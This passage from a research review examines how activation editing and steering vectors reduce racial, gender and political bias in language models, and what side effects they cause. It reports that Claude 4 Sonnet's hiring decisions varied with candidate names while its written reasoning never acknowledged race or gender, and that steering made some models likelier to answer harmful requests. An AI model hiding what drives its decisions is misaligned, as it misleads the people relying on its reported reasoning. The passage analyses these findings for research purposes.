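| HIRING | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4 | 3.95 | +6 |
| Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37 | 6.52 | +23 |
| Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +21 | 23.03 | −5 |

In the first row, projecting out a random subspace worked nearly as well as projecting out the race subspace. The published acceptance rates are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of 400 profiles. If so, decisions still differed for about 23 profiles after the race edit and about 34 after the random one, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that the race subspace itself transferred.

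In the second row, the score fell because Gemma now accepted fewer than 4% of applicants. In the third row, replacing the entire activation with an average worked about as well as replacing the race component (5.05), so the result provides little evidence about the subspace.

Transfer in the opposite direction was somewhat better. A subspace from the bulleted list reduced the score on ordinary ADMISSIONS profiles from 10.94 to 6.44 and hardly changed the acceptance rate, while a random subspace did not help. LLaMA's ADMISSIONS subspace did not transfer usefully, and on HIRING it made the model accept everybody. Nguyen and Tan conclude that developers will probably have to fit the edit to each task.

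### Realistic job applications

Karvonen and Marks reached a more optimistic conclusion with larger models and real CVs. They changed the names and pronouns on CVs from the information technology sector and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, the instructions were enough to keep the gaps between groups below about two percentage points.

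The gaps returned when the prompt included details of an actual job, so testing the instructions only on plain CVs would not have revealed them. With text about Meta's locations and company culture, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed their gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The largest average gap was 12 points.

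The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name on 63 CVs, but it never acknowledged race or gender in its reasoning on them. In one case it found Tamika Williams "interview-worthy" but rejected Todd Baker, whose CV was otherwise identical, for lacking modern technology experience.

The edit is the affine one described in the background section. Karvonen and Marks computed one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, using the short synthetic decision prompts of Tamkin and colleagues, and applied the edit along both directions at every layer and token. In four open models, the edit cut the gaps on real CVs to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. This held even for CVs on which only a university affiliation signalled race, which is good evidence that a direction learned from names transfers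 to a different cue.

This edit does not meet the LEACE standard. Karvonen and Marks divide each coordinate of the difference of means by its standard deviation, so the direction they neutralise is not exactly the one along which the means differ. Some of the difference remains, and a linear probe might still detect race. Even so, the gaps in decisions nearly disappeared.

The side effects of removing demographic information varied. MMLU accuracy is a measure of general ability, and the last two columns show the share of candidates the model chose to interview in the realistic setting. All figures are in per cent.

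| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviews before | Interviews after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain Gemma-3 12B's increase of 13.5 points. Raising one racial group to the level of the other would close a 12-point gap and raise the average by 6 points. Even an equally large gender gap would add only another 6, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient towards everybody. The main experiments include no comparison with random directions, which would show how much of the effect comes from general disruption.

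### Which groups the models favour

The gaps Karvonen and Marks found always favoured Black and female candidates. They suspected that passages in Meta's text about diversity caused this, but the gaps remained about as large after they deleted those passages.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found the same pattern with an automated search. One language model proposes attributes that might affect a decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and rewrites each application with and without them. The search keeps attributes that significantly change the decisions but are cited in the reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In hiring, the gaps were about 3 to 5 points. Across six models tested on hiring, loans and university admissions, all 22 gender biases found favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities.

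Those counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because several entries can measure the same bias in the same model, once by changing pronouns and once by changing first names. The hiring test also reused the CVs from Karvonen and Marks. But the loan and admissions data were new, and the result is hard to dismiss because it had no exceptions. The search also found that models sometimes do mention race. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

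The small models behaved differently. When names were the only sign of race, Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, while LLaMA 3.2 3B favoured Asian and Latino applicants for jobs, and White applicants did worst. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, Gemma's preference reversed, and it admitted 19% of White applicants and 57% to 71% of the other groups. One possible explanation is that post-training trains models to avoid disadvantaging minorities, but a small model does this only when race is explicit, while a larger one also does it when race is implied by a name. None of these studies tested that explanation, and the mortgage study found no racial gap in Gemma-3-12B.

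An auditor therefore should not assume in advance which group a model favours. Affine editing works the same way whichever group that is, whereas a steering vector that compensates for a bias against one group would worsen the opposite bias.

### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

Model size is the most obvious difference between the studies. Karvonen and Marks edited models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's had 2 to 3 billion. Larger models may represent race more uniformly, as Marks and Tegmark found for truth.

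The edits were also derived differently. Distributed alignment search trains its subspace to reproduce changes in one kind of decision, at the last token, where the model is about to answer. The subspace may therefore capture a name's influence on that particular answer, and there is little reason to expect the same influence in another prompt format. A difference of means captures how the activations differ when the text signals one group or the other, regardless of the model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks also averaged over many kinds of decision, whereas each of Nguyen and Tan's subspaces came from a single template. Liu and colleagues found that more varied training data greatly improved transfer for truth probes, and the same could hold for race.

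An edit at one layer and one token may not keep demographic information out of the decision, because the applicant's name is still in the prompt and attention heads in later layers can copy information about it to the last token again. Editing every layer and token prevents this.

Finally, the studies measure bias differently. Suppose that for 100 of 1,000 CVs, a model interviews only the Black candidate, for another 100 it interviews only the White candidate, and it treats the two alike on the rest. The gap in interview rates is zero, but a BiasScore for two races would be 10. In Nguyen and Tan's own HIRING result, averaging changed Gemma's gap between White and Black applicants from 7.5 points to −1.5, which would count as a success by the other study's measure, but the BiasScore fell by only 38%. Some of the remaining differences may come from individual names rather than race. The difference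 in metrics can't account for all of the disagreement, though, because an edit that makes a model reject nearly everybody is a failure by any measure.

The most informative next experiment would apply the affine edit, at every layer and token, to Gemma 2B on Nguyen and Tan's prompts. If directions from the synthetic prompts closed the gaps between groups in both the free-text and the bulleted format without changing the acceptance rate much, the difference in method would explain the disagreement. If they didn't, model size would be the more likely explanation, and running distributed alignment search on Gemma-3 27B with real CVs would test it. Both experiments should measure the gap between groups, the BiasScore and the acceptance rate, and compare each edit with a random one of the same size.

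## Steering experiments on stereotypes and political views

Removing race or gender information suits decisions about individual applicants, but it helps less when a model completes a sentence about nurses or answers a question about abortion. In those cases, researchers usually add a vector meant to push the model towards less stereotyped or more balanced answers. These vectors often lower a bias score, but they also change answers on other subjects, and some of the improvement may occur because models decline to answer more often.

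### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the early reference case, tested 29 features related to social bias and politics. The researchers picked them from the millions in a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They steered the model by adding a constant amount of one feature's direction to the residual stream throughout the prompt and the answer. They measured the effects on BBQ, on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and on two knowledge tests, MMLU and PubMedQA.

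At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on the knowledge tests, regardless of the feature steered. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) illustrates the decline with the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model produced continuations with both "he" and "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it wrote "she" and added that nursing was historically female-dominated. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of continuing the sentence.

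Within the usable range, the main effects were:

| Feature | Strength | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias up 10%, age bias up 13% |
| Multiple perspectives | 0 to 5 | Overall bias down about 3%, age bias down 17%, disability bias down 7% |
| Anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers up 50%, anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% |

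The political figures are in percentage points, but it is unclear from the post whether the BBQ figures are percentage points or proportions. The small figures are also uncertain because the researchers estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question.

Steering the anti-abortion feature shifted immigration answers more than five times as much as steering the immigration feature did. Prompts had similar side effects. When Durmus et al. told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose the anti-immigration answer 16% of the time, compared with 51% when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. The model therefore seems to link the two issues even without steering. The link is inconsistent, though, since the model chose the anti-immigration answer 41% of the time when the prompt expressed strong support for abortion rights.

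Steering with a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic treats as a neutral result. If the questions had two options, a model answering at random would also score 50%, so the figure alone is weak evidence of balance.

Side effects between social groups are also common in other models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that methods targeting one kind of bias on StereoSet frequently worsened other kinds.

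### Why a feature's label does not predict its effect

Anthropic labelled the features by the texts that activate them. The effect of steering depends on something else, namely how later layers respond to the added vector. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along a feature's direction $d$, the score $s$ of an answer changes by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h s \cdot d$$

where $\nabla_h s$ measures how sensitive the score is to each coordinate of the activation. The texts that activate the feature do not appear in this formula. Two features could activate on the same articles about sexism, yet one could make a stereotyped answer more likely and the other less likely.

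The "gender bias awareness" feature may raise the gender bias score because it makes the model focus on gender. That would fit the nurse example, where the steered output used the stereotyped pronoun and commented on it.

Steering also adds the vector on inputs where the feature would normally be inactive. This feature may not activate on questions about age, so the texts that do activate it give little indication of how steering with it will affect answers to those questions. A feature's label is only a guess at its effects, so a developer has to measure them on the intended task and on others.

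### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compares the effects of steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning concentrates the variation in activations along fewer directions, so a vector for stereotypes overlaps more with vectors for other behaviours.

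They warn that aggregate scores hide such side effects. StereoSet's combined score shows how this can happen. It multiplies $L$, the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful option to an unrelated one, by a factor for how evenly it chooses between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options:

$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

Here $S$ is the percentage of stereotyped choices. With $L = 80$ and $S = 60$, the score is 64. If steering only makes unrelated options less likely, raising $L$ to 90, the score rises to 72, although the model chooses stereotypes as often as before.

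Most assistants in use are fine-tuned, so an intervention that works on a pretrained model needs to be tested again on the version people will use. That test should count stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated outputs separately.

### Do personas reduce bias or redistribute it?

Feng and colleagues argue that "persona steering" redistributes bias instead of reducing it. They steered with prompts, not by changing activations, so their results do not directly test steering vectors. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone with a high or low level of one of six personality traits, such as honesty or agreeableness. They compared these 12 personas with each model's default behaviour.

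In one test, the models continued sentences about different social groups, and software scored the sentiment of each continuation from −1 to 1. A persona that makes a model more cheerful about everyone raises the average score without making it fairer. Feng and colleagues therefore measured the average difference between groups:

$$G = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $\mu_i$ is the mean sentiment for group $i$. Their "amplification gap" is $G$ with the persona minus $G$ without it. Invented scores for three groups show what it can detect:

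| | Group A | Group B | Group C | $G$ | Amplification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 | |
| More cheerful about everyone | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Smaller differences | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| A and C trade places | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 |

The measure distinguishes a change of tone from a real reduction in bias. It cannot detect the last case, in which bias shifts from one group to another, so researchers also need to check each group's score.

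Of the 144 combinations of model, persona and subject area, a small minority showed a change distinguishable from zero. If personas had no effect, about seven would still do so at the 95% level. In GPT-4o-mini, high agreeableness narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11, while high openness widened the gap between religious groups by 0.09. These results come from different personas, so they do not show that a single persona moves bias from race to religion. The largest reliable change was in Llama, where low agreeableness widened the gender gap by 0.28.

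On ambiguous BBQ questions, no persona consistently lowered bias, and the low-honesty persona raised Llama's average bias score to 54.5 out of 100. The category scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each category had only about 30 questions, so its score is imprecise. In a word-association test, the default models scored 0.93 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 means completely stereotyped, and most personas did not change the scores.

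These results are good evidence that short persona prompts do not reliably reduce bias. The evidence for redistribution is much thinner.

### Social bias compared with other biases

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared social bias with three other families of bias: those in judgement (such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), the presentation of information (such as preferring whichever product comes first) and response habits (such as picking the first option). The questions about social bias came from BBQ.

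The first probes were over 99% accurate, but only because they detected an instruction to avoid bias that appeared in just one of the two kinds of prompt. In a second version, both kinds contained similar guidance. For social bias, one stated that demographic information often provides useful cues about people, and the other that it does not reliably predict behaviour.

The new probes were 93.9% accurate for social bias and 98.2% to 99.8% accurate for the other families. The best layer for social bias was layer 2 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 79 in Qwen2.5-72B, both of which have 80 layers. For most other combinations of model and bias family, it was around layer 40. Huang and colleagues infer that models encode stereotypes through different mechanisms from other biases. But the two prompts still differ in wording, and a signal that peaks at layer 2 could easily reflect that wording. The probes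 may have learned which guidance the prompt contained rather than whether the model was relying on a stereotype.

Subtracting the difference of means reduced the share of biased answers by 29.7% for social bias and by 26.0% to 28.4% for the other families. However, random and orthogonal control directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A vector built for one family also worked nearly as well on the others.

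Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of broad structure shared between biases. It is at least as plausible that steering disrupts the model's answers in general, because any disturbance that changes answers can lower a score that counts only particular answers as biased. They also tried 31 strengths at three layers on 100 examples per family, so some of the reduction could come from choosing a setting that scored well by chance. On the BBQ questions, a vector that only made the model more cautious would also appear to reduce bias.

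The drop in performance on other benchmarks varied more than the benefit of steering. In Qwen, steering against social bias lowered average performance on 25 other benchmarks by 0.3 points, while steering against judgement biases lowered it by 19.0 points.

### Preference for Standard American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides better evidence that a steering vector can change the intended behaviour. It tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in African American English (AAE) and translations into Standard American English (SAE). Five of the six preferred to continue "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered the strongest preference for SAE.

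The researchers computed the average difference between activations for the AAE and SAE versions of 7,000 tweets. To choose where to add this difference, they corrupted the words that mark the dialect, restored the original activations one at a time, and picked the four layers where restoring activations did most to bring back the AAE continuation. They then tested the models on 2,000 other pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each model chose the continuation that matched the dialect of the context.

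| Model | AAE, unsteered | AAE, fine-tuned | AAE, steered | SAE, unsteered | SAE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

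Steering outperformed fine-tuning in every model. The SAE columns are a control, because a vector that promoted AAE everywhere would have made the models worse at continuing SAE text. Accuracy on MMLU and school maths problems changed by at most 2.5 points.

Three native speakers of AAE also compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They marked steered text as exaggerated less often (5.1% against 35.2%). The speakers were members of the research team, but their expectations can't easily explain so large a difference because the comparison was blind.

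Much of the bias remained. The steered models still chose SAE after 34% to 50% of the AAE contexts, and their preference for SAE, measured with log probabilities, fell by only 7% to 21%. When classifying sentiment, Llama-3.1-70B gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label 65% of the time after steering, up from 51%.

The test tweets came from the same collection as those used to build the vector, so the results may not hold for speech or longer writing. The study also did not test whether steering reduces bias in decisions about AAE speakers, such as whether to hire them.

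### Results on other datasets

Two studies built vectors from BBQ and tested them elsewhere. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used 110 pairs of prompts with the same question but different answers. In the published example, one prompt ends with the stereotyped answer and the other with "Not enough information". The method adds the vector to an activation only when a classifier detects bias in it.

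The vector from such pairs points partly towards abstaining. Its effects on six older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters fit that description:

| Test | Is "unknown" an option? | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| UNQOVER (questions without enough information) | Yes | Accuracy up 8 to 37 points |
| CrowS-Pairs (sentence probabilities) | No | Stereotyped preferences down 0.4 to 1.5 points |
| CEB (written continuations) | No | Bias score down 0.2 to 6.1 points out of 100 |

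However, the models did not answer "unknown" to everything. On BBQ, steering raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 90.2%. The context gives the answer to half of BBQ's questions, so the steered model must have got at least 80% of those right. The 90.2% is probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues trained the classifier on four-fifths of the same dataset.

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, also found smaller gains on benchmarks other than BBQ. They built eight vectors for an older Mistral model, each from 300 pairs based on BBQ examples about one kind of bias, such as age or religion. The average gain was 12.8 points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to provoke biased answers, and 1.1 on StereoSet. The religion vector lowered the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5. MMLU accuracy fell by 3.9 points, compared with 23.4 points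 after fine-tuning on the same BBQ examples.

The CLEAR-Bias result is the best evidence of transfer here because CLEAR-Bias's multiple-choice questions can require a model to choose between two groups. The model can still refuse, and Siddique and colleagues did not report abstentions separately.

### Did the models just abstain more?

An "unknown" answer on BBQ is right or wrong depending on the context. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) calls it appropriate abstention when it is right and over-abstention when it is wrong.

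*DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) measures over-abstention directly. Its method, direct steering optimization, uses reinforcement learning to find small changes to the model's activations. It penalises the model for giving the answer it usually favours for an occupation, such as assuming that a doctor is a man, and rewards any other answer. As defined, the reward is the same for "don't know" as for an answer against the stereotype.

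The experiment tested language models on identifying whom a pronoun refers to. The bias column below gives the average gap for each occupation between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers in ambiguous sentences. The last column combines the published accuracy with the "don't know" rate, assuming that accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | Bias | "Don't know" on clear questions | Clear questions answered correctly |
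|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.4 | 13.6 | 76 |
| With a standard steering vector | 34.1 | 30.9 | 55 |
| With DSO | 5.9 | 45.6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 10.9 | 87 |
| With DSO | 6.6 | 17.9 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 26.2 | 74 |
| With DSO | 26.9 | 26.5 | 73 |

The smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-3B, became much less biased but also stopped answering many questions it could have answered. The larger Qwen model kept most of its usefulness, and Llama's bias fell by more than half with almost no extra abstention. Steering can therefore reduce bias without causing over-abstention. Qwen2.5-3B's lost answers show up only in the "don't know" column.

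Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested models that process images and found clearer evidence of redistribution than the persona study did. A standard steering vector cut Gemma-3-12B's overall preference for stereotyped answers from 18.3% to 8.2%, but the average gap within each occupation grew from 26.5% to 30.9%. Opposite biases in different occupations had partly cancelled out in the overall figure.

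The studies that steered activations compare as follows:

| Study | Source of the vectors | Tested on other data? | Check for abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Features learned without bias labels | Yes | Overall accuracy only |
| Huang and colleagues | Prompts for each bias family | Yes, but random directions did nearly as well | No separate count in the main results |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Tweets | No, other tweets from the same collection | Not needed, as the test compares two continuations |
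| Li and colleagues | BBQ | Yes | Overall accuracy only |
| Siddique and colleagues | BBQ | Yes | Overall accuracy only |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Pronoun questions | No, same dataset | "Don't know" rate on clear questions |

Steering with Anthropic's "multiple perspectives" feature lowered bias while BBQ accuracy stayed steady. This is encouraging, but overall accuracy is only a partial check. If it covers both ambiguous and clear questions, extra "unknown" answers could have raised accuracy on the ambiguous ones, where "unknown" is correct, and lowered it by the same amount on the clear ones.

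*Beyond Bias Scores* tries to prevent this when constructing the direction. It computes how sensitive the model's scores for the anti-stereotyped, stereotyped and "unknown" options are to the activation, giving three gradients $g_A$, $g_S$ and $g_U$. It then takes the difference between the first two and removes the part that lies along the third:

$$d = (g_A - g_S) - \frac{(g_A - g_S)\cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U\rVert^2}\, g_U$$

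Because $d$ is at right angles to $g_U$, a small change along $d$ shifts the balance between the two groups and leaves the score for "unknown" almost unchanged. A large change could still affect that score, so the method also measures how often the model answers. It puts all questions from the same BBQ template in either the training set or the test set, which a random split would not ensure.

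## Joint measurements: how truthfulness and bias affect each other

If truthfulness and fairness share directions inside a model, steering for one should change the other predictably. The few studies that measure both find that interventions on one often change the other, but whether the other improves or worsens usually varies from model to model.

### SteeringSafety

Anthropic's tests on Claude 3 Sonnet had already found that steering has off-target effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark to measure such effects across many behaviours. The latest version groups 18 datasets into nine areas. These tests bear most directly on truthfulness and bias:

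| Behaviour | Test |
|---|---|
| Implicit bias | BBQ questions |
| Explicit bias | Agreeing or disagreeing with toxic statements about social groups |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Questions about a supplied text, which may be inconsistent or lack the answer |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Factual questions based on Wikipedia, without a text |
| Misconceptions | TruthfulQA with two options |
| Political views | Choosing between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement |

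The other datasets cover reasoning, moral judgement, refusal of harmful requests, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

Siu and colleagues steered three older models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) against each kind of bias and hallucination separately. They also steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Three of their five methods use the difference of means. One sets the activations' component along that direction to zero, another sets it to a neutral value, and the third adds the difference as a steering vector. The other two methods add the main direction of variation, either among the activations or among differences between randomly paired activations. The standard version discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

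The benchmark scores each intervention by its effectiveness, meaning the improvement in the target behaviour, and by its "entanglement", meaning the typical change on the other datasets:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $n$ is the number of other datasets. Squaring gives large changes more weight. For example, entanglement is 9.5 points if steering shifts the score on one of ten datasets by 30 points and leaves the rest unchanged, but 3 points if it shifts all ten scores by 3 points.

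Steering against bias had an effectiveness below 20% in every case, perhaps because the models already did well on these tests. Steering against hallucination was less consistent. Two methods gave Llama a relative gain of about 50% in accuracy on the Wikipedia questions, but its accuracy started very low, and even the steered models scored about 15% or less on the validation questions.

The next table shows the side effects in percentage points. The harmful share is the part of the squared change that made a score worse.

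| Other behaviour | Steering against hallucination | Harmful share | Steering against bias | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | | |
| Hallucination | | | 2.2 | 52% |
| Misconceptions and distorted rewording | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |

Steering against hallucination mostly made bias worse, while steering against bias reduced hallucination about as often as it increased it. These results are hard to reconcile with a single direction that makes a model both more truthful and less biased. However, the average effects are small, and some of the hallucination tests have only 100 to 231 questions.

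Individual models had larger side effects. Steering against intrinsic hallucination greatly changed implicit bias and political leanings in Gemma, which moved left, and Llama, which moved right. These changes were especially large without the check on ordinary instructions. Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which changes activations only when a prompt resembles the target task, but Llama still became far more explicitly biased, less moral and more likely to answer harmful requests.

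Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. With conditional steering, Qwen became much less accurate on texts containing inconsistent information. In the same model, reducing implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias. This may be because withholding judgement is often the right answer on BBQ, the implicit bias test, whereas the explicit test requires the model to reject a toxic statement. A vector that made the model less willing to commit itself could therefore improve its score on the first test and lower it on the second. Conditional steering was also poorly targeted here, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions that were not supposed to trigger it.

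The political results need particular caution. Across the standard steering runs, Llama gave no valid answer to 67% of the political questions and Gemma gave none to 35%. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two option letters, which may differ from the answer a user would read. Steering can also make a model favor a letter regardless of the answer it labels. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a large average effect, relative to random vectors of equal length, when answers kept their original labels, but none when the labels were reversed. Shih and colleagues likewise found that part of a steering effect stayed with the old label after they changed what the labels meant. A shift in political answers is therefore more convincing if it persists when the options are swapped.

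Siu and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that side effects may arise from superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.3, a push of 10 along one also moves the activation by 3 along the other.

General damage to the model would explain much of the same pattern. Of the 990 side effects in the signed analysis, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero, but the harmful ones accounted for 84% of the squared change. When a model scores well above chance, a disturbance can lower its score more than it can raise it. The benchmark compares steering methods with one another and with the unsteered model, but not with random directions, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

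### Giving each behaviour its own attention heads

Side effects are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to change several behaviours at once. Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, tried to avoid conflicts by editing different attention heads for each behaviour. They tested Llama-2-13B-Chat on three tasks:

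- **Factuality:** 209 questions with a false premise, such as how long the sun takes to travel from its rising in the west to its setting in the east. The model should correct the premise.
- **Preference bias:** 120 questions that ask the model to choose between options such as capitalism and socialism. The model should refuse.
- **Exaggerated safety:** 200 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process?" The model should answer.

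To find the relevant heads, they paired each prompt with a slightly altered one that should reverse the model's response. They patched the activations of one head at a time, holding the other components fixed, and measured how much the model's answer changed.

They then recorded each chosen head's output under instructions for the desired behaviour (+) and the undesired one (−), and fitted a normal distribution to each set. The edit moves an output to the corresponding place in the desired distribution:

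$$x_+ = \Sigma_+^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}\,(x_- - \mu_-) + \mu_+$$

For a single coordinate, suppose the undesired outputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the desired ones have mean 5 and standard deviation 2. An output of 3 is one standard deviation above the undesired mean, so it becomes 7, which is one standard deviation above the desired mean.

The table compares the percentage of desired responses under this method and under the one from *Representation Engineering*, which adds directions to whole layers.

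| Method | Factuality | Preference bias | Exaggerated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.6 | 10.8 | 67.0 |
| Whole layers, one task at a time | 90.4 | 39.2 | 95.0 |
| Whole layers, three directions averaged | 72.6 | 5.0 | 61.0 |
| Separate heads, one task at a time | 89.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 |
| Separate heads, all tasks together | 86.1 | 53.8 | 88.5 |

Two of the tasks need opposite changes, with more refusals on the preference questions and fewer on the harmless ones. If one task needs the vector $v$ and the other needs $-v$ at the same place, the two edits cancel. Editing separate heads could avoid this conflict, because different heads may respond to different prompts, which would let the model refuse one question and answer the other. However, every head adds its output to the same residual stream, so later layers still receive the combined result. Editing all the heads together scored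 3 to 9 points lower than editing for one task at a time, which suggests that some interference remained.

The choice of heads mattered much less for factuality than for the other tasks. In a separate comparison, random heads scored 84.7% on factuality and the selected heads 85.2%, a difference of one question out of 209. The selected heads scored 89.5% in the main results, but even with that score, selection would not explain most of the gain. On the other two tasks, random heads had almost no effect.

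The overlap between tasks is also less informative than it looks. Factuality shared two heads with the other tasks. Xiao and colleagues report this as 4%, which implies about 50 heads per task. Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share about as many (1.6 on average). Preference bias and exaggerated safety shared seven, far more than expected by chance, probably because both depend on whether the model refuses.

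These results support using separate heads to control refusals on different kinds of question. They provide little evidence about social bias, because "bias" here means stating a preference, and any refusal counts as success.

Other methods separate the steering vectors instead of the heads. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) penalises overlap between vectors while learning them, and limits how many act on each token. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) transforms the activation space so that the vectors are at right angles. In one of its examples, positions along the directions for coordination and power had a correlation of 0.87 before the transformation. When vectors are at right angles, pushing an activation along one doesn't change its position along the other, but later layers can still combine the two. Even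 if such a method works, that doesn't show that the model kept the concepts separate before the method was applied.

### Does training for truth change political scores?

During post-training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model is trained to make high-scoring answers more likely. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested whether training reward models to prefer true statements also gives them a political leaning. The study measured the reward models' scores, not their activations, so it cannot show whether truth and politics share a direction inside the model.

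"On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" reports an experiment in which Pythia models of three sizes were trained on each of four datasets to score true statements above false ones. The datasets were TruthfulQA, the science questions in SciQ, claims about Wikipedia entities in FEVER, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to be similar in style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

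Political content in the training data is an unlikely explanation. A keyword search followed by manual checks found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other datasets, and Fulay and colleagues removed it before training. A GPT-3.5 check of 1,000 examples per dataset also found little.

A simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words served as a test for differences in style. It reproduced the left-leaning pattern for the generated facts, so wording may explain the result on that dataset. It did not clearly match the results on the other three datasets, though a larger model could learn stylistic cues that short word sequences miss.

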